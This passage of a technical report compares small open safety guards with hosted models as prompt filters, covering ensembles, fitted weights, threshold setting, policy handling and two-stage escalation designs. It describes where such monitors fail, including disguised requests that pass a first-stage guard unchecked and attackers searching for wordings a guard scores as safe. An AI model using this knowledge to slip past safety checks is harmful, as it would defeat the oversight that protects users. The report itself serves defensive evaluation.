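| 0.5 | 0.884 |
| 0.2 | 0.910 |
| 0 | 0.929 |

Copies of one guard that differ only in their seed are near the top of this table, so combining different guards could in principle help more than combining such copies.

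Suppose each small guard has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 and the hosted model has 0.95. By the same reasoning, a combination of two guards could match the hosted model only if their errors correlated at 0.21 or less. Five guards would need a correlation of at most 0.51, and above 0.61 no number of guards would be enough.

Guards with similar origins are unlikely to have low correlations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same errors. The usual remedies are to vary the training data, text representation or model type, or to penalize agreement during training. Open guards often have much in common. For example, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard both start from Qwen3 base models. A developer might do better to combine one of them with an encoder that comes from another family and was trained on different labels.

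### How reliable are fitted weights?

When two guards' errors are strongly correlated, the guards seldom disagree, and a developer can learn which deserves more weight only from their disagreements. If two guards each have a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and their correlation is 0.8, the best weights are equal. But a developer who fitted the weights to 100 labelled prompts, half of them unsafe, could give the first guard anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the total weight. With 1,000 prompts, the range would be about 35% to 65%. These are rough 95% ranges from the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression.

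On familiar traffic, badly estimated weights do little harm in this example, because putting all the weight on one guard lowers the ROC-AUC only from 0.863 to 0.850. With ten guards and a few hundred labels, a regression is more likely to fit chance patterns. A penalty that pulls the weights towards each other would limit this, and a plain average is the extreme case, where all the weights are equal.

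This is a practical problem because expert labels are scarce. Experts checked only 964 prompts in ExpGuardTest, all on finance. A developer who split them evenly would have 482 for fitting and 482 for testing, and couldn't use either set to determine how much weight to give a guard on medical prompts.

A change of source can do more damage. For example, the fully tuned encoder in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* ranked prompts better than the untuned Ministral 8B on Aegis 2.0 but much worse on WildJailbreak. A stack fitted on Aegis 2.0 would probably give the encoder more weight than Ministral, which would be a mistake on WildJailbreak. Collecting more labels from Aegis 2.0 wouldn't correct the weights for WildJailbreak, but it would make the developer more confident in them.

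Fitted second models sometimes work on new sources. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, each time on a dataset left out of the fitting. Models that learned from examples in their instructions raised accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, with smaller gains for the stronger guards. Fine-tuned models were less reliable. One based on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 helped all three guards, but one based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama made Qwen3Guard and a GPT-OSS guard less accurate. Adding a second model of that size also removes much of a small guard's cost advantage.

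### What happened to BAGEL's high score?

BAGEL, an ensemble of very small classifiers, shows how much a new test can change the assessment of a combination. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Ni and colleagues (2026) tuned nine copies of the 86-million-parameter Llama Prompt Guard 2 on nine public datasets. In the February 2026 version, a router predicts which dataset a new prompt most resembles, using features such as its length and share of capital letters. BAGEL then runs the matching copy and four others chosen at random, 430 million parameters in all, and averages their probabilities.

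The February version reported an F1 of 0.922. The current version reports 0.757 for an ensemble with 430 million parameters, and 0.772 for one with a router that uses 324 million.

The most likely reason for the drop is that the test is harder. In February, the team held out 20% of each of the nine datasets, so every copy's test included prompts from the source it had trained on. Two datasets supplied 85% of the prompts. The current test uses sources not used in training.

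The share of unsafe prompts also changed, which makes the two F1 scores hard to compare. The error rates from February imply that about 53% of the test prompts were malicious, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.69. In the current test, flagging every prompt gives 0.886, which implies that about 80% of the prompts are malicious. BAGEL scored well above the flag-everything baseline in February and now scores below it.

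That doesn't prove that BAGEL ranks prompts badly. On the current test, a guard that caught 61% of the malicious prompts and flagged no safe ones would have an F1 of 0.757, the same as a guard that flagged 72% of all prompts at random. Balanced accuracy is more informative here, and ShieldGemma now leads on it, although in February BAGEL scored 92% and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 67%.

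BAGEL's router may have been part of the problem. In February, it identified a prompt's dataset correctly 81% of the time from surface features alone, so the datasets must have looked quite different. A router that relies on those differences has little basis for choosing a copy when a prompt comes from an unfamiliar source. Even on familiar data, the best-matched copy missed many attacks when used alone, and averaging it with randomly chosen copies helped.

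### Averages and fitted combinations of small judges

Barrios and Barrios (2026) ran a more thorough test in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, an audit of models that judge images with text. They prompted 14 open general-purpose models, with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters, to decide whether a request was safe in the pictured situation. For example, asking for the best camera settings for photographing trains is safe above a rail yard but not on the track. The results may not carry over to text guards, because these models were prompted to judge safety rather than trained as guards.

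The audit compared several ways of combining the models' scores. This table gives the mean ROC-AUC on three test benchmarks:

| Method | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| LFM2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.800 |
| Four small models, majority vote | 0.779 |
| Four small models, Dawid–Skene | 0.779 |
| Four small models, CARE-SL tuned on labels | 0.743 |
| Four small models, agreement weighting | 0.800 |
| Four small models, plain average | 0.799 |
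| Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, equal weights | 0.835 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 0.847 |

Dawid–Skene estimates each voter's reliability from how the votes agree. CARE-SL is a recent method designed for judges with correlated errors. Barrios and Barrios tuned it on 15% of the labelled cases, but it still ranked prompts worse than the plain average did. Its score improved to 0.791 with seven models. None of the four-model combinations was clearly better than LFM2.5-VL-3B alone.

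On one benchmark, the pair of models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.860 for its better member, but the audit chose this pair from many. When Barrios and Barrios resampled the data and repeated the selection each time, the chosen pair's average gain over its better member was only 0.005, with a 95% range from −0.030 to 0.041.

Choices based on the two development benchmarks often failed on the three test benchmarks. Of the 91 possible pairs, Qwen3.5-9B and LLaVA-1.6-7B scored highest on the development benchmarks, but they scored 0.811 on the test benchmarks, well below Qwen3.5-9B alone. Fitting the weight between the two smaller models on the development data lowered their test score from 0.836 to 0.822, and instead adding a third model chosen on the same data lowered it to 0.824. Even fitting only a threshold on 100 labelled cases reduced balanced accuracy by more than one point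 in 21 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark.

Barrios and Barrios also examined what makes a pair useful, using ten pairs on five benchmarks. A pair gained less over its better member when the two guards made the same errors, but a difference in quality between them mattered more. Reducing the correlation of errors from 0.8 to 0.2 was associated with a gain of about 0.046 in ROC-AUC, while a partner with a ROC-AUC 0.10 lower was associated with a loss of about 0.044. The actual correlations varied much less. On one benchmark, they averaged 0.39 for pairs built on the same language model and 0.27 for the others, a difference worth less than 0.01 in ROC-AUC. Only two of the ten pairs beat their better member. Developers should therefore give more weight to the quality of each guard than to how much the guards differ.

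Other ways of improving a small judge didn't help much either. None of the seven small models gained more than 0.001 in mean ROC-AUC from corrections applied to one model at a time. A wider set of methods, including some that rewrote the instruction or ran the model again, gained at most 0.009 on average, though one raised the best score on a single benchmark from 0.864 to 0.914.

The audit also tested hosted models on the benchmark where the pair did best. The pair got 83.0% of the 1,200 cases right, compared with 88.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.8% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The hosted models returned only verdicts, so this isn't a fair comparison of rankings. The pair's threshold was the average score of all the cases, which works well only because half of them were unsafe. With a threshold fixed in advance on other data, the pair's accuracy fell to 74.1%. A rule based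 only on image size got 82.3%, so the benchmark is flawed, although the pair's two members ranked cases almost as well when the images were all the same size.

### Mixing hosted judges

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* fitted combinations of text judges, but all five judges were hosted general-purpose models. The dataset had 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. Each judge gave a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the team converted to one of six scores from 0 to 1. The team then searched for the weights and threshold with the best F1 on four fifths of the prompts and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

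| Judges combined | Combinations tested | Combinations that beat their best smaller subset | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best combination (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored 0.021 higher than GPT-5.1 alone. That is about seven fewer errors in 929 prompts, and it is the best result from 25 combinations, so some of the gain is probably luck. Many combinations did worse than one of their members. Noisy fitted weights are a plausible cause, since each fit included only about 127 attacks.

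Adding a weaker judge sometimes helped more than adding a stronger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest F1 of the five, but adding it to GPT-5.1 raised F1 by 0.002, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.004. These differences are too small to support a general rule. The team also tested open guards separately, and Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an F1 of only 0.54. They didn't add it to a mixture, so it is unclear whether a guard that weak would still help.

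### Does a hosted model make the guards redundant?

If a developer adds a hosted model's score to the stack, the guards are still useful only if they provide information that the hosted score lacks. Let d₁ and d₂ be the class separations of the hosted model and one guard, and r the correlation of their errors. Under the same assumptions as before, the best weights give a combined separation D, where:

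D² = (d₁² − 2r·d₁·d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − r²)

The guard adds nothing when r = d₂/d₁. For a hosted model with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 and a guard with 0.90, that happens at a correlation of 0.78. These are again illustrative values:

| Correlation of errors | ROC-AUC, plain average | ROC-AUC, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| 0.8 | 0.939 | 0.950 |

Fitted weights have an advantage over a plain average, which gives the weaker guard the same weight as the hosted model. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.58, the plain average ranks worse than the hosted model alone. A regression can avoid this by giving the guard little weight, if it has enough labels. Above 0.78, the best weight for the guard is negative, which in theory cancels some of the shared errors, but a negative weight could easily make the ranking worse on new traffic.

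BELLS-O gives a rough estimate of the real correlation, at least for plain harmful requests and a large open model, gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-120b also missed 33 of them. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about four of the same prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, this overlap implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the two models' scores on harmful prompts. Some of the prompts both models missed may have debatable labels, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

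Even so, combining the two helps a little. Flagging every prompt that either flagged would have raised the detection rate from 94.9% for Qwen3Guard alone to 97.0%, with a false-positive rate of at most about 0.3%. The models are almost equally good on these prompts, so each adds something despite their correlation of 0.8. On jailbreaks or specialist prompts, where one may be much better than the other, the weaker one might add nothing at the same correlation.

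To test whether the guards add anything to the hosted model's score, a developer can fit one regression on that score alone and another on that score plus the guards' scores, then compare their ROC-AUC on the same prompts, none of them used for fitting. The test needs graded scores from the hosted model, because if it returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the guards can look useful merely because they break its ties. A small gain may still not justify running all the models, because calling the hosted model for every prompt loses the money and time the guards would save.

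## Under what conditions is a small guard competitive?

A small guard is most likely to match a hosted model when its training data resembles users' prompts and covers the safety policy, and the deployer sets its threshold using real traffic. If one of these conditions fails, a hosted model usually does better, though limits on time, money or data sharing may still favour the guard. A deployer can also use the guard for clear cases and the hosted model for the rest.

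### Familiar prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91% of public prompts correctly but only 34% of newly written ones. The public prompts mostly state their aim openly, such as a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. The paper's 145 new prompts often hide their aim behind a plausible work-related reason. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database.

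The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. We can use the paper's totals to work out what share of the unsafe prompts each guard caught, but only as a range, because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Unsafe caught, public | Unsafe caught, new |
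|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy halved, but it caught about the same share of unsafe prompts in both sets. For the top three guards, the drop in accuracy reflects a real decline in performance.

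The guards' developers may have trained them on the public prompts. Young suspects this but says the data can't prove it. Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder, or their labels may follow a different idea of harm. One of the new prompts is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a security trainer might well ask. Young's annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but a guard trained on another policy could reasonably disagree with them.

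BELLS-O supports the second explanation. Qwen3Guard's detection rate was only seven points lower on the plain requests that Waibl and colleagues wrote than on the public ones, while GPT-5.2's was almost twelve points lower. New wording alone therefore seems to reduce a guard's detection rate only slightly when the request is plain. Exposure to public prompts might still explain why Qwen3Guard fell below Granite Guardian 3.3 by more than the margin of error, which is about eight points.

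Young tested no hosted model, so we can't tell whether one would have done better on the new prompts. GPT-5.2's lead over dedicated detectors on jailbreaks suggests that it might have. Deployers should consider the form of a prompt as well as its subject when judging whether it is familiar to a guard, because guards tuned on one source also lost accuracy on others.

Unusual prompts can make a guard write an ordinary answer instead of a verdict. Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material the prompt asked for. Deployers should therefore never show a guard's text to users, and should decide in advance how to handle a missing verdict.

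### A policy the guard already knows

A hosted model can be given a new policy in its instructions, while most guards learned one policy in training. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply unfamiliar policies. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three written policies of increasing difficulty. The first contains about 16 independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that no model can know from training.

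The model must list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven of them. The score is the share of cases in which its list is close enough to the correct one, averaged over four levels of strictness. The strictest level requires an exact match, and the loosest typically allows one missing rule and one extra. Some guards can judge only one rule at a time, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the test that way. These are the scores in percent:

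| Model | Policy given | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Rule by rule | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Rule by rule | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Rule by rule | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 |
| FlexGuard (8B) | Rule by rule | 46.9 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
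| DynaGuard (8B) | Rule by rule | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Only the two 8B guards are small, and both are far behind GPT-5.5 even though their developers built them to accept custom policies. Judging a conversation against each rule separately also takes 16 to 33 calls, which removes much of a small guard's cost advantage.

The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because small errors add up over a long list. If errors are independent, a model that judges each of 16 rules with 97% accuracy gets the whole list right 61% of the time, while one with 94% accuracy does so 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also count the wrong rules as a share of all the rules that the model listed or should have listed. This error rate is 13.1% for GPT-5.5 and 22.2% for FlexGuard on independent rules. When the rules have exceptions and conditions, the rates are 11.3% and 34.0%, so the larger model is clearly better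 at handling complex policies.

Earlier models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families wrote and labelled the benchmark, which may help their successors score well on it. But that can't be the main reason the small guards scored low, because the 120B open guard almost matched GPT-5.5 when both judged rule by rule.

The pattern is similar on social media posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the platform Bluesky, many with images, and labelled them by hand under the platform's rules. They gave models either the written policy, about 3,000 words long, or examples of past moderation decisions. These are the results on 1,000 random posts:

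| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | Policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
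| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The hosted models did about as well with examples as with the written policy, but using examples cost 2.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts are unsafe, so the difference between Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 could be due to chance.

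Llama Guard 4's weakness is harder to dismiss, because a different threshold wouldn't fix it. Given the Bluesky policy, it flagged slightly more posts than Llama 4 Scout, its general-purpose base model (7.5% against 6.7%), but caught far fewer of the unsafe ones. However, the policy was unfamiliar to Llama Guard 4, and so were the posts, since Meta trained it to judge conversations with chatbots. The test can't separate the effects of the two.

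Tuning can teach a guard a new policy, as it did with Safety Sentry, but it requires labelled examples. A small guard is therefore a better choice when the policy stays the same long enough to justify the labelling. If the rules change every month, rewriting a hosted model's instruction is much easier than collecting new labels.

### A threshold set on real traffic

A guard that ranks prompts well can still block too many if the deployer sets its threshold on the wrong data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Four detectors read a chat model's internal signals, and the fifth only measures how improbable the text is. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset, then ran the detectors on real messages.

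One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of harmless messages. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but the team calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK also flagged fewer harmless messages when the team set its threshold with the same number of ToxicChat prompts, so the problem was the source of the original prompts rather than their number.

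Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered detection. On Llama 2, the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one type of attack, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

Most small guards work differently from these detectors, so these error rates don't predict theirs. But small guards can also flag too many harmless prompts, because any threshold will do so if real harmless prompts score higher than the ones used to set it. The text-only detector had the same problem, flagging 12% to 17% of ToxicChat's harmless messages.

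The false-positive rate matters so much because most traffic is safe. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, and that a guard has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

- It catches 95 of the 100 unsafe prompts.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe prompts, which is 495.
- Of its 590 flags, 495 are false, or about 84%.

Perfect recall would lower that share only to 83%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% without changing recall would lower it to 51%, and cutting it to 0.1% would lower it to 9%. When unsafe prompts are this rare, a hosted model's ranking advantage helps most if it comes from giving lower scores to the highest-scoring safe prompts, because that reduces false alarms.

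A deployer with mostly safe traffic can control false alarms without any labels. If the guard flags only the top-scoring 1% of recent prompts, its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 1%. Estimating recall still requires labelled unsafe prompts. A deployer with no traffic can't set a cut-off this way and may prefer a hosted model, because in Hsiao's tests the verdicts of recent hosted judges were already close to those at their best cut-off.

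### When time, money or privacy decides

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, explains that deadlines, high volume or the need to run on a user's device can rule out the strongest models. It adds that a service can often check a prompt while the main model prepares its answer. The user then waits longer only if the check takes longer than the main model needs to start replying.

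An extra second hardly matters for a research assistant that takes a minute to answer, but it would be noticeable in a voice assistant. The delay also adds up for an agent whose every step must be checked before it runs. Over 200 steps, the roughly 0.8-second difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3Guard in BELLS-O would add more than two and a half minutes.

Whether cost matters depends on how common unsafe prompts are. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 cost 36 cents more per 1,000 prompts than Qwen3Guard. Suppose a hosted model costs this much more and catches five percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, it catches one more unsafe prompt for every 2,000 prompts screened, at an extra cost of 72 cents. If only 0.01% is unsafe, each additional catch costs $72. That may be worth paying to catch a request for help with a weapon, but not to catch a mild insult.

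If a hospital or bank may not send users' messages to another company, it can't use a hosted model, however much better that model performs. The small guard then competes with the best open model the organisation can run itself. That model could be strong, since gpt-oss-120b came within a point of GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy on the jailbreaks in BELLS-O. However, gpt-oss-120b is too large to run on a phone.

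### Sending only the unclear prompts to a hosted model

A two-stage design uses two thresholds. The small guard allows prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to the hosted model. If the guard costs c₁ per prompt, the hosted model costs c₂ and a share e of prompts goes to the second stage, then:

average cost per prompt = c₁ + e × c₂

A guard that passes the prompts it can't settle to a hosted model saves money over using the hosted model alone only if it settles more than c₁/c₂ of prompts, where c₁ is the guard's cost per prompt and c₂ is the hosted model's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this condition and warns that the share settled can change with traffic, so a design that saves money at launch may later lose it. At BELLS-O's prices for Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2, the guard would have to settle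 more than 27% of prompts.

The example below uses invented error rates and 100,000 prompts, 1% of them unsafe. The guard blocks 60% of the unsafe prompts and allows 4%. It blocks 0.1% of the safe prompts and allows 92%. It sends the rest to the hosted model, which catches 90% of the unsafe prompts it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| Outcome | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
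| Guard allows | 40 | 91,080 |
| Guard blocks | 600 | 99 |
| Hosted model blocks | 324 | 391 |
| Hosted model allows | 36 | 7,430 |

The system has a recall of 92.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The hosted model processes 8.2% of the prompts, so at BELLS-O's prices the average cost is about 17 cents per 1,000 prompts, compared with 49 cents for the hosted model alone.

The 40 unsafe prompts that the guard allowed and the 99 safe ones that it blocked never reach the hosted model. Even a perfect hosted model would therefore leave recall at 96%. The missed unsafe prompts are also hard to find afterwards, because only about one in 2,300 of the prompts the guard allowed is unsafe. A random check of 1,000 allowed prompts would most likely find none.

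Disguised requests make this worse. Qwen3Guard missed about two thirds of the unsafe prompts in Young's new set. If it gave them low scores, a two-stage system would allow them without asking the hosted model, even though these are the prompts where the hosted model could help most. Attackers can also search for wordings that the guard scores as clearly safe. The deployer can reduce these misses by lowering the bottom threshold, but then has to pay for more calls to the hosted model.

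### Measured results of two-stage designs

The closest published test on user prompts has a small guard in both stages. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, paired their own encoder, which has 147 million parameters, with the 8B YuFeng-XGuard. The encoder passed on every prompt for which its confidence was below a set level. These are the results on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts:

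| Set-up | Share sent to the 8B guard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 |
| Confidence below 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 |
| Confidence below 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 |
| 8B guard alone | 100% | 85.8 |

Sending 43% of the prompts closed 57% of the gap between the two guards. Sending a random 43% would have closed very roughly 43% of it, so the encoder's confidence was only a moderately good predictor of its errors.

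The time saved was also small. For single requests, the encoder took 0.020 seconds and the 8B guard took 0.051. The two-stage system would average about 0.042 seconds if the encoder sent 43% of requests on to the guard. At 62%, it would average about 0.052 seconds, slightly slower than using the 8B guard for everything. A hosted second stage is slower and usually more expensive, so the same first stage would save more.

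In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) got better results detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by using a hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the second stage. The first stage was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal states of the model answering the user. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either stage alone. The team also reports beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

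The margins of error mostly overlap, so it is uncertain whether accuracy improves, but the probe does save compute. However, it needs almost no extra compute only because the main model has already computed the internal states. Customers who use that model through an API can't read those states, so they would need a separate guard.

The cost of the first stage matters a lot in Anthropic's two-stage system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The first classifier checks conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. It never blocks them, but passes about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that costs three times as much per check. The first stage still accounts for about 77% of the total cost because it reads everything.

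The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than Anthropic's previous single classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost by a factor of three, so the two-stage design contributed a factor of about 1.8. Later, replacing the first stage with a probe and adding a probe to the second cut the cost by another factor of eight.

Testers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate in the two-stage system and the single classifier, roughly nine per million attempts. The similar rates are reassuring, but they are based on only five weaknesses in one system and two in the other.

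A second stage helps only with prompts that it gets right and the first stage gets wrong. *SafeRoute* (2025) therefore trains a router to recognise such prompts from the small guard's internal representation, instead of relying on the guard's confidence. The gain from perfect routing can be large. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of fact-checking, sending the frontier model exactly the 20.2% of claims that the small model got wrong would have raised balanced accuracy to 82.9%, compared with 73.8% for the frontier model alone.

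The real system scored far below that. It scored 75.8% when the team chose the escalation threshold on the test claims, but 74.1% when they chose it on separate claims. Almost all of its apparent lead over the frontier model came from choosing the threshold on the test claims.
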